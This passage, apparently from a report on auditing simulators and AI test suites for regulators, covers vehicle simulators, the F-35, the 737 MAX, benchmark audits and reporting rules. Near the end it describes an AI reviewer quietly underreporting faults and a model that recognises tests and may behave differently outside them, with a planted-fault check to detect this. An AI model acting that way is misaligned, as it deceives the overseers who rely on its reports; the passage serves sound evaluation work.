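Which of two simulators looks more accurate can depend on the measure used. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a real vehicle that stopped in 18 centimetres with a pure software simulation and a vehicle-in-the-loop set-up. The vehicle-in-the-loop set-up reproduced the deceleration more than ten times as accurately as the software simulation, but its stopping distance was 5 centimetres too long, while the software simulation's was about 2 centimetres too short. Overestimating the distance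 is the safer error. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make either set-up look better, so the reviewer should have the choice in writing beforehand.

### Relying on the developer's word

The manufacturer supplies almost everything in the credibility assessment, including the description of the tool, the rating of its importance, the staff records, the thresholds and most of the comparisons. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compared five approaches to simulation credibility, including a NASA standard, two industry frameworks and the European Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles. They described such approaches as "largely declarative" because the approaches rely on self-reported information and give outsiders few ways to check it. This criticism applies most directly to the two industry frameworks. Barbedienne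 and colleagues called the Commission's regulation a useful baseline, but general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour.

The criticism comes from insiders, since several of the critics work for carmakers or their suppliers, and one of the frameworks comes from the French research institute that employs most of them. They consider the problem worst when a supplier delivers the model. To protect their secrets, suppliers can package a model so that the carmaker can run it without seeing how it works. The carmaker then declares to the authority that it trusts the model, without having read its equations.

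Barbedienne and colleagues also argue that credible parts do not guarantee a credible whole, because small errors that are acceptable in each part can add up. In the braking example, a reviewer checking the parts might separately accept a reaction time that is 0.05 seconds too short and braking that is 4 percent too strong. Together, these errors shortened the stopping distance by 1.4 metres. The critics suggest measuring how much each part affects the result that matters for the decision. They concede that the usual methods vary individual inputs and do not directly show how much a whole part contributes.

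Confirmatory testing answers part of this criticism. If the simulator predicts the result of a test that the authority chose, the authority does not have to read a supplier's equations or trust a training record. The test also covers the whole chain at once, so it can reveal errors that add up between parts. It works best when the authority keeps the scenario secret until it asks for the simulated result, and receives that result before anyone drives the car. Otherwise the manufacturer can tune the simulator to the scenario.

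A few tests cannot prove much, however. If the authority picks ten scenarios at random and the simulator and the track agree in all ten on whether the car passes, the arithmetic behind the 95/95 rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the simulator is wrong in no more than about a quarter of all scenarios. Showing with the same confidence that it is right in at least 95 percent of them would take 59 tests with no disagreements. No authority is likely to pay for that for every vehicle, so it is better to concentrate the tests on scenarios where the simulated margin is small or the conditions are unlike those in the manufacturer's own comparisons.

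If a simulated and a physical test disagree, and the authority has them run again until they match, it discards its best evidence. Repeating a test makes sense when somebody has found a specific fault, such as a dummy in the wrong place. The file should then include both attempts.

The authority also needs people who can do all this. Without skilled auditors, it will probably only check that every section of the manufacturer's file has been filled in, which is the outcome the critics fear. France led a workshop in May 2026 on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to build on the new rules for driverless vehicles, and the group wanted virtual tests to remain an alternative to physical ones. They had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility or the skills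 that auditors need.

### The F-35's two simulators

A customer that doesn't want to rely on the developer's simulator can build its own. The US Department of Defense did this for the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, and it took far longer than planned.

The Pentagon needed to know how the F-35 would fare against many modern air defences and enemy aircraft at once, but no test range can reproduce those conditions. Its operational test office, DOT&E, considered a simulator the only way to evaluate the aircraft properly, short of actual combat against a comparably armed enemy. The test plan included 64 scored trials with pilots flying the simulator. Of these, 11 covered defence against enemy aircraft, 22 defence against cruise missiles, and 31 a combination of attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

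Lockheed Martin had been developing a simulator for this, the Verification Simulation (VSim). In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work to a government team at the naval air station in Patuxent River, Maryland, where it became the Joint Simulation Environment. The programme office expected it to be ready in 2017. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report covering 2021, the schedule then slipped by nearly a year each year.

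DOT&E wrote that the team had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation. Accreditation meant comparing the simulator, part by part and as a whole, with data from F-35 flight tests. In May 2021 specialists from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute concluded that the project needed more money, more people and stronger support from everyone involved.

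Pilots completed the 64 simulated F-35 combat trials on 21 September 2023, six years after the original target, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). Technical problems and the pandemic contributed to the delay. The rules required the results before the Pentagon could approve full-rate production, but Lockheed Martin had already built more than 900 F-35s by then. If the trials had revealed a serious weakness, hundreds of aircraft would already have had it.

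The government's simulator was not fully independent either. It contained "F-35 In-A-Box", Lockheed Martin's own digital model of the aircraft, and the company helped to integrate it. If that model overstated the range of the F-35's radar, pilots in the simulator would detect enemies too early in every trial. Comparison with flight tests could expose such an error in conditions that pilots had actually flown, but was less able to do so for the dense defences that made the simulator necessary. The government did gain control of the simulated surroundings, the accreditation schedule and the running of the trials, so the contractor no longer owned the facility where its aircraft was tested.

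Nobody can know whether VSim would have been ready sooner or whether DOT&E would have accepted it, but the F-35 experience suggests that taking over a simulator takes more than rewriting software. The new team has to learn how the product behaves, obtain the developer's model and the flight data, make other people's programs work together, and then validate the whole simulator again. It also has to keep the simulator up to date as the product changes. In 2020 DOT&E noted that new F-35 software was due every six months, but that planners were doing little to collect the flight data needed to revalidate the simulator for each release.

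A customer that wants its own simulator would benefit from starting years before it needs the results and securing the right to the developer's model and test data in the first contract. For most products, a cheaper arrangement is enough. The customer can leave the simulator with the developer, write the scenarios itself, have its own staff run them, and compare a sample of the results with physical tests that the developer has not seen.

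### The Boeing 737 MAX

A faithful simulator can still give misleading results if the people who set up the test leave out part of the failure. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. False readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

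During design, Boeing had to rate the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Pilots flew this case in an engineering simulator, and Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight, a category that is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less analysis. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem quickly and respond correctly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board described the simulator tests in September 2019. Boeing's engineers had moved the simulated tail at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the nose drop and the trim wheel beside their seats turn with the tail, and could feel the control column grow heavier. But the engineers did not simulate any of the faults that could make MCAS act by mistake, such as a false reading from the sensor.

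In a real aircraft, a false reading can also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments show different airspeeds and altitudes. The tests included none of these effects, so the pilots dealt with one clear problem. The crews of the two flights had to find that problem among several warnings, some of which suggested other problems.

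Boeing told the investigators that the tests had focused on how pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS movement, whatever its cause. One test can cover every cause in this way only if the causes have no other effects in the cockpit. Comparing the simulator with flight tests would not have revealed that such effects were missing if the flight tests had set off the movement in the same way. A reviewer could have found the omission on paper by listing everything the crew would see, hear and feel when the sensor failed, and comparing the list with what the simulator presented.

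Airlines' training simulators had a separate fault. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged correcting their software, which had been unable to reproduce some flight conditions. According to press reports, the simulators had made it too easy to turn the trim wheel by hand. At high speed, with the tail far out of position, air pressure can make the wheel extremely hard to turn. Pilots who practised on the simulators could have learned to rely on turning the wheel by hand in conditions where that might not work.

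The investigators recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require Boeing to reconsider its safety assessments for the MAX, accounting for how all possible cockpit alerts and indications affect pilots' responses. They recommended the same for other airliners whose makers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. They also asked the agency to work with human-factors specialists to develop better methods for testing such assumptions, and to require manufacturers to use them.

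That last recommendation treats the pilot as a part of the simulation that also needs validation. A test pilot who expects a failure in the simulator will probably react faster than an airline crew on a routine flight. A careful test would use ordinary airline pilots, not tell them which failure was coming, and record how long each took to recognise it.

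## Checking test suites for AI models

Unlike a simulator, a test suite runs the real product, so its reviewer mainly has to check the questions, the computer on which the AI model works, and the program that marks its answers. A mistake in any of these can change a score by more than the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

### The parts of a suite

A task is the instruction the model receives, such as a request to fix a bug in a program. The environment is the set of files and tools the model can use. The reference answer is the solution the suite's builders consider right. The test harness scores the replies by comparing text, running hidden tests on the model's code, or asking another AI model to judge.

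Each part can fail in both directions:

| Part | A fault that lowers the score | A fault that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction is to sort some records, but the hidden test accepts only one order, which the instruction never mentions | The model saw the task and its solution during training |
| Environment | The instruction tells the model to use a tool that nobody installed | A file containing the solution sits in the model's working folder |
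| Reference answer | It is wrong, so a correct reply fails | It is wrong in the same way as a common mistake |
| Test harness | It rejects "$5.00" because the reference answer is "$5" | Its tests check so little that half-finished work passes |

The sorting and missing-tool examples come from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, and the dollar example comes from Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025).

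Whether an inflated or a deflated score matters more depends on what the score is for. Developers want high scores on coding suites, so outsiders tend to look for inflation. On a suite that measures dangerous abilities, developers present a low score as reassurance, so a harness that rejects correct answers can make a dangerous model look safe.

Faults in a test harness can greatly distort a model's score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity suites built by other groups, using 10 models and 48,662 questions. The harness of one suite, RedSage-Bench, cut off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers, so its replies were cut off before they contained an answer, and the harness scored blanks. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before scoring raised its result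 by 85.9 percentage points. If the suite had measured willingness to help attackers, its harness might well have counted those blanks as refusals.

Changing the rule that extracts an answer from a reply moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect was 1.3 points. A reviewer who tests a harness with only one model can easily miss a fault that ruins another model's score. When Berriche and colleagues ran everything through one common harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one suite.

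### An audit, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests whether its new model can break into 200 small simulated computers. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds on 20 percent or more. The model breaks into 24, so the developer reports a success rate of 12 percent.

The reviewer first gets the frozen version of the suite, including the harness and its settings, and chooses which tasks to check. A reviewer can check every task in a suite of 200, but should draw a random sample from a suite of 5,000, because tasks already marked as suspicious don't show how common faults are in the rest. If 59 random tasks contain no fault, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the suite is faulty, by the arithmetic behind the 95/95 rule. If 30 out of 100 are faulty, the true share is probably between about 21 and 39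 percent.

Next, the reviewer runs the reference answers through the harness. All of them should pass. Suppose 30 fail because the simulated computers lack a program that the official attack needs. The model failed all 30 of those tasks, but it had no fair chance on them. Leaving them out gives 24 successes in 170, or 14 percent.

The reviewer then submits empty answers and deliberately wrong ones, all of which should fail. Suppose an empty answer passes four tasks because the test looks for a file that was there from the start. If the model being tested had also passed those four, removing them lowers its score to 20 in 166, or 12 percent. The most useful wrong answers resemble real mistakes, such as a half-finished repair or a number in the wrong units. If an AI model grades the answers, it is also worth submitting a report that confidently claims success when no work was done.

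The validator then reads the transcripts, which record what the model did on each task. Suppose that in 18 of the 146 remaining failures the model got into the computer, but the harness stopped the run too early or could not read the answer. Counting those as successes gives 38 in 166, or 23 percent, which is above the developer's threshold. The validator also reads the transcripts of passes, because a model that names the official solution before opening any files probably remembers it. Someone who reads only failures will find only the faults that lower a score, so their corrections can only make the model look better than reported.

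For doubtful tasks, several experts should judge separately, before they see each other's verdicts or an AI's. A question isn't necessarily faulty when most strong models disagree with its reference answer. Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker with web search to examine 998 questions flagged by such disagreement. It confirmed an error in the reference answer in only 238 of them, while in 653 the reference answer was right and the models were wrong. A Stanford team did much better by combining statistics with an AI reviewer, and 84 percent of the questions it flagged across nine suites had real flaws, according to Stanford HAI. Deleting every flagged question without checking it would still remove some that are merely hard, which would inflate scores.

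The last step is to run the developer's model again, with the same settings and number of attempts, and compare the scores. This catches selective reporting and lucky runs but not a faulty suite, since the same wrong reference answers will produce the same wrong score.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, built SWE-Bench Pro from the change histories of real software projects. In each task, a model has to add a feature, and the harness runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI had recommended the suite to other developers after giving up on an older one, SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the suite.

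OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the suite). In a second review, five experienced engineers looked at every flagged task, formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1 percent).

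OpenAI found four main faults. Some tests required details that the instruction never mentioned, some instructions left out whole requirements, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests also checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. This last fault raises scores, while the other three lower them. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the suite, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

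The published numbers allow a further check on the 80.3 percent:

$$0.803 \times 731 \approx 587 \qquad 731 - 249 = 482 \qquad 587 - 482 = 105$$

The engineers judged 249 tasks broken and the other 482 not broken. The best model passed about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks, or at least 56 using the agent-assisted count of 200 broken tasks. Its score on the 482 tasks could be anything from 70 percent, if it also passed all 249 broken tasks, to 100 percent.

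Weak tests can explain only some of the 105 passes. They were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks whose main fault should have made a good solution fail. Perhaps the model guessed the missing details, or the engineers were too strict. The model may also have seen the original repairs in its training data, much like a code being tuned to the experiments later used to test it. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the transcripts might be.

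Neither of the audit's reviews covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so any faults the filter missed remain. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the suite is broken and no longer recommends it.

### EVMbench and FrontierMath

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench to test whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The suite contains 120 flaws taken from 40 earlier security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, reviewed part of the suite in March 2026 and found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" do not exist.

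One of the four supposed flaws would let an attacker drain a deposit by forcing a subtraction below zero, which wraps round to a huge number in old versions of the programming language. The contract uses a newer version, which cancels the transaction instead. Another would let an attacker collect a refund twice by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails. Models gain credit for reporting these non-existent flaws and lose it for correctly ignoring them. Running each attack against the contract as written, the second step of the audit above, should have exposed all four as false.

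OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it is developing AI security tools, but anyone who can read the contracts can check its claims. It did not say how much of the benchmark it reviewed, so the four errors it found do not yield an error rate. It deliberately chose the most recent audits. Most of the others predate the training of the top-scoring models, so those models had probably been trained on the published reports. EVMbench switches off web access during the test, but this does not remove what a model learned in training.

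FrontierMath shows that expert vetting is not enough either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built this suite of very hard mathematics problems with professional mathematicians and later audited it itself. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was higher after human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent of the original 350 in total.

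If all those errors made the harness reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 percent on the old version. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching 87 percent on the easier tiers. The ranking of models stayed similar, but rankings can change more. In the Stanford study, correcting a suite moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second place.

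Epoch deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result about its own work, but it was less open about who paid for the suite. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. A developer that can see the questions can prepare for them without training on them directly, so scores on the part OpenAI has access to are weaker evidence of ability for OpenAI's models than for other developers' models.

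### An automated audit of 168 suites

Wang and colleagues, at Duke University, Stanford and the company Together AI, used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 test suites built by many different groups. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instruction, environment and tests and had to cite a file for every fault it reported. It found a major fault in 25.7 percent of the tasks and a minor one in another 15.1 percent.

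The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2 percent, where most answers are numbers that a program can compare. It was highest, at 42.2 percent, in safety and alignment, the suites that a regulator would most want to rely on. About half the faults in that group were in the scoring, which often relies on an AI judge or a list of criteria.

The agent makes mistakes too. Experts who reviewed 56 of the major faults fully agreed with 73 percent of them and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. Those 56 came from 12 prominent suites, and the agent's accuracy on the other 156 is less certain. The agent also misses faults. The maintainers of one suite, Terminal-Bench 2, had repaired 21 faults without knowing of the audit, and a version of the agent that could also read records of past runs found 14 of them. If the agent raised false alarms and overlooked faults at these rates everywhere, the two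 errors would roughly cancel and about a quarter would still be a fair estimate, but nobody has shown that the errors cancel.

### Re-running developers' scores

Epoch AI's independent tests supported developers' published scores on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions written by academic researchers. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA's hardest subset and found no statistically significant difference from any of the published scores. GPT-5 scored 84.5 percent in Epoch AI's test, compared with the 85.7 percent OpenAI reported. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta scored 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI did.

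Epoch's results are good evidence that developers did not greatly exaggerate their scores, but weak evidence against small exaggerations. Because Epoch's scores vary by chance, its test would have missed any gap below about four to six points. Seven of the eight published scores came from developers (a third party supplied Mistral's), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, by a little over a point on average. By chance alone, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in sixteen.

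Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for disagreement about method. FrontierMath leaves more, because a model can use tools and think for a long time. OpenAI reported a score of 32 percent on it for its o3-mini model, while Epoch measured 11 percent. A reader complained about this gap in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both scores can be correct if one side gave the model more time, more attempts or better tools, so a published score should include those settings.

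### How an audit can mislead

An audit is itself a calculation, with its own software and its own bugs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined a common kind of audit that edits the questions in a suite. Rewording a question should leave a model's answer unchanged, while reversing its meaning should usually change it. They audited five safety suites with two small open models and recorded every mistake they made on the way. They sorted the mistakes into five classes:

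- The edit never reaches the model. The audit changed how the answer options were labelled, but the scoring program built its questions from a different file. On two suites every "edited" question was identical to the original, so the suites would have looked perfectly stable.
- The harness cannot read the answers. On one suite, a pattern-matching program recognised the answer in only 44 percent of a model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.
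- The scoring does not follow the suite's rules. One model scored 99 percent on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. This looked like excellent fairness, but the program had taken the stereotyped sentence as the right answer.
- The error bars are wrong. The original and edited versions of a question belong together, and an analysis that treats them as unrelated gives a misleading uncertainty.
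- The number has two readings. BBQ, a suite about social bias, swaps the group that a person belongs to, and a fair model should not change its answer. One model didn't change at all, but it was also scoring 34 percent on questions with three options, about what guessing would give.

None of these mistakes shows in the final figures. One of them, a second scoring fault, arose while the researchers were fixing an earlier bug, and they noticed it only by inspecting the raw output for each model and suite. They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their own ten combinations of model and suite could pass all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals.

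The study is small, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. Their main recommendation, which takes little effort, is that auditors publish a log of each bug they found, the wrong number it produced and how much the repair changed that number. The reviewer of an audit can also plant a few known faults in the suite beforehand. If the audit misses them all, it provides little evidence about whether the suite has other faults.

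### When AI builds or reviews the suite

AI models now write many tests and, as OpenAI's and Wang's audits show, review them too. The same model often writes a program and the tests for it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that a second model write the tests from the specification alone, before it sees the program. The first model gets examples of what failed but never the tests, so it cannot tune the program to them. The second model does not repair anything, because it would then be judging its own work. A person decides in advance what has to be shown, and also decides whether to release the result.

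The researchers tried the idea, without the human approval steps, on three small services, including one for booking rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its tests, and all the programs were correct. The researchers then ran the tests on 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one deliberate error. Over five runs, the builder's own tests caught 85 percent of the faults. Tests written by a fresh copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 95 percent. The additional faults were in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but had not tested.

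GPT-5.5, from a different company, caught only 85 percent in the second role. This seems at odds with the usual advice to have someone with a different background do the checking. But the study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task. Because all the programs were correct, the study also could not show whether the arrangement keeps bad software from being released.

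The experiment's most instructive result came from a bug in the researchers' own harness, which ran every test function without its inputs. As a result, a whole class of tests failed on every program, including the correct ones, and these made up 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. Before the bug was fixed, the arrangement with both stages of checking would have blocked a correct program in 14 cases out of 15. After the fix, it would still have done so in eight. The clue came from the builder's reply to one of the complaints, which explained that the test functions lacked their arguments. Running the reference answers first, and stopping when they failed, would have found the fault before the experiment started.

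The equivalent for an AI-written test suite is to give a second model the tasks without the reference answers and have a person review every task where its answer differs from the reference. Two copies of the same model may share a misunderstanding, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so a person also needs to check some of the tasks on which they agree.

An AI reviewer could also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. Checking a suite of dangerous tasks may involve reading material that the model's training discourages it from handling, and a reviewer that held back for this reason would report fewer faults.

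In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Different standards probably explain the difference, and a researcher made the final decisions, but the totals would look much the same if the agents had deliberately underreported broken tasks.

A reviewer can also plant faults in a test suite and give it to the model twice, described once as a safety test and once as ordinary software, then compare how many faults the model catches each time. If the model caught 60 percent under one description and 50 percent under the other, the reviewer might need about 400 planted faults to tell that gap from chance. With fewer faults, people should recheck a random sample of the tasks that the model passed.

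### What outsiders may inspect

Most outside evaluators depend on what a developer agrees to show them, but even paid evaluators can keep some freedom. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and Epoch kept editorial control over the report. Epoch was not financially independent, since it offers such evaluations as a service to developers.

Early access does not guarantee a useful test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model before its release. The model's output mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor's did, and Apollo concluded that this made its results far less informative, according to the newsletter Transformer. Even with a suite that has no errors, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

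Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The office may do so to check whether the developer complies with the law, if the documents the developer supplied are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel that advises on the Act. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

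*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can include. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the computers that run the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluation, since a developer with a record of the questions in a secret test suite could train its next model on them.

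The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert in writing.

These powers are limited. Access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission does not have to use the powers. The regulation is about access to the model and does not list the developer's test suites, their reference answers or the transcripts of past runs, which a reviewer needs for most of the audit described above. The clause about employees' access might cover those files, since employees can open them, but a developer could dispute that. The AI Office can also ask about internal testing in a "structured dialogue" before it requests access, though answers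 are a poor substitute for the files. The experts must keep what they see confidential, so other researchers will rarely be able to repeat their work.

A reviewer who has to negotiate for access should ask for the transcripts and the test harness before the model's weights. With these, one person can rerun the reference answers, try blank ones and read the failures, all within days. Some tasks, such as questions about growing viruses, may be too dangerous to hand over. The reviewer can read those at the developer's offices, as Florida's Professional Team does with hurricane modellers' trade secrets.

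## Checking again after approval

An approval covers one version of a tool, for one use, on the evidence available at the time. Developers then correct errors and add features, so the version in use gradually diverges from the one the reviewer tested. The product can also change while the tool stays the same, for instance when a carmaker fits new brakes. Companies also apply old tools to new cases, as Mitsubishi did in 1992 when it adapted its flow code from square tube layouts to triangular ones. Real events can also contradict the results of a tool that passed every test.

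A rule can require whoever changes a code or a product to report the change, because it is deliberate. Accidents are unplanned, and a regulator learns about a tool from one only if somebody recorded what happened and compares it with the calculation.

### Reactor cooling codes: the 50°F rule

US reactor owners must tell the NRC about changes and errors in the codes they use to model cooling accidents. The rule is in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The text in force in July 2026 had not changed since 2007.

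The owner estimates how much each change or error shifts the peak cladding temperature in the worst calculated accident, and must report any effect at least once a year. If the effect is more than 50°F (28°C) in either direction, the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. NRC staff then set the schedule within 60 days, unless the agency has already approved a scheduling system for the plant.

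The owner adds up the sizes of small corrections, ignoring plus and minus signs, and a total above 50°F also triggers the 30-day report. The invented corrections below apply to the reactor from the 95/95 example, whose hottest run reached 2,060°F against a limit of 2,200°F.

| Correction | Effect on peak temperature | New estimate | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam cooling formula used below its valid pressure | +18°F | 2,078°F | 18°F |
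| Newer data for decay heat | −15°F | 2,063°F | 33°F |
| Wrong gap between fuel pellets and cladding | +12°F | 2,075°F | 45°F |
| Mistyped size of the break | −9°F | 2,066°F | 54°F |

The steam, decay heat and gap corrections go into annual reports. The correction for the mistyped break triggers the 30-day report, although it is the smallest of the four and lowers the estimated temperature. Together, the four corrections have raised the estimate by only 6°F.

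Ignoring the signs makes sense because corrections can interact. A different break size changes how much water is left in the core, which changes the effect of an error in steam cooling. If the owner estimated each effect separately, nobody has yet run the code with all four corrections in place. A new analysis would do that, and it might give 30°F instead of 6°F.

The rule allows the reactor to keep running in the meantime, as long as the estimate stays below the limit. If the code had calculated 2,190°F, the steam cooling correction alone would have raised it to 2,208°F. Although that change is well under 50°F, it would exceed the limit, so the owner would have to report it as an event and propose immediate steps to restore compliance.

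The owner estimates the size of its own error, so if the estimate is too low, a serious mistake can go unreported until the annual report. The threshold also applies only to temperature. The same regulation caps oxidation of the cladding at 17 percent of its thickness, but an error that affects only oxidation triggers no report until it pushes the result past the cap.

### A proposal to approve the process instead of the method

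The rules for replacing a method differ from those for correcting one. An owner must currently ask the NRC before departing from a method described in the plant's safety analysis report, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that Power Magazine dates to 1 July 2026, would loosen this. An owner could have the NRC approve a programme for verification, validation and estimating uncertainty for a particular method. The owner could then change that method without asking the NRC again, if the new version met the programme's criteria. The proposal's summary of its major provisions does not mention the 50°F rule. According to ExecutiveGov, the first major reactor rule the agency finalised under the 2025 executive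 order was the one on demonstration reactors, on 22 October, so the July proposal was still pending then.

The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from adopting better tools, because each one can require a licence amendment. Owners of new types of reactor would gain most from a change, because they could use operating data to improve the codes without a full review each time.

The NRC also cites the FDA's 2023 guidance on medical devices as a sign that other regulators are moving from checking models to checking processes. The comparison is loose, because the FDA guidance covers models that companies submit to the FDA as evidence. The NRC's proposal would let the owner use a changed method without anyone at the NRC looking at it first.

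The NRC accepts that one generic programme would not suit every method, and it would approve a programme for each. That would guard against a programme written for fuel rods being used for containment pressure. It would help less with errors that the programme's steps don't cover, such as Mitsubishi's mix-up in the handover between two codes that each had a validation report. If the rule goes through, the NRC could pick a few changed methods each year and have their owners calculate an experiment without seeing the measured results.

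### Florida: small errors, fast suspensions

Once it has accepted a hurricane model, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology wants to hear about any difference between that model and the one insurers are running, even if the difference changes no result. The modelling company must report it without delay, explain how it arose, and rerun a set of standard calculations with both versions. The consequences depend on the largest change in the average yearly loss for any ZIP code:

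| Largest change in any ZIP code | Time to correct the model | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | No correction needed, only documents | Remains accepted |
| Up to 1 percent | 14 days | Remains accepted unless the company misses the deadline |
| More than 1 percent | 60 days | Suspended at once, and withdrawn if the company misses the deadline |

A separate test covers the losses expected in rare, very bad years. The company proposes the category, and the commission's chair checks it with at least three of the state's hired specialists. The commission itself reviews any revised model whose results have changed.

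Suppose a model gives an average yearly loss of $3.00 per $1,000 of cover in one ZIP code, and a programmer finds that the figure should be $3.02. That is a change of 0.7 percent, and the company has two weeks. If the figure should be $3.04, a change of 1.3 percent, the commission suspends the model for the whole state, even if every other ZIP code is correct.

Florida's rule is much stricter than the NRC's. Florida can be this strict because an insurer whose model is suspended can turn to another accepted model, while a reactor without an accepted cooling calculation might have to shut down. But a company that expects immediate suspension has a reason to argue that an error is under 1 percent, so the chair's check matters a great deal.

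If a company updates its software without changing the Florida results, it certifies this and the chair decides whether to look further. The commission accepts larger changes if they come from new geographic data. When ZIP code boundaries move, for example, the company lists every ZIP code centre that shifted by a mile or more and explains any loss that changed by over 1 percent.

The commission's procedure covers the model and sets no rule for insurance rates already based on a faulty version. The state's insurance regulator oversees rates. The chair must send that regulator a copy of each acceptance letter, but when a model is suspended, the procedure requires a letter only to the modelling company. If a fault had made a homeowner's rate slightly too high for years, nothing in the procedure would start a refund.

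Every acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on 1 November 2029, and corrections made before then do not extend it. Insurers may use an expired model in rate filings for another 120 days, until 1 March 2030. The NRC's rule sets no expiry date, so an accepted cooling code can stay in use for decades if each change is small and reported. A fixed date has the advantage of applying even if nobody notices a problem.

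### Driverless vehicles: reports from the road

The UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, which also govern the credibility of simulators, add monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a monitoring and reporting framework intended to cover the life of the vehicles. The framework responds to events on the road, whereas the NRC and Florida respond mainly to changes in a tool.

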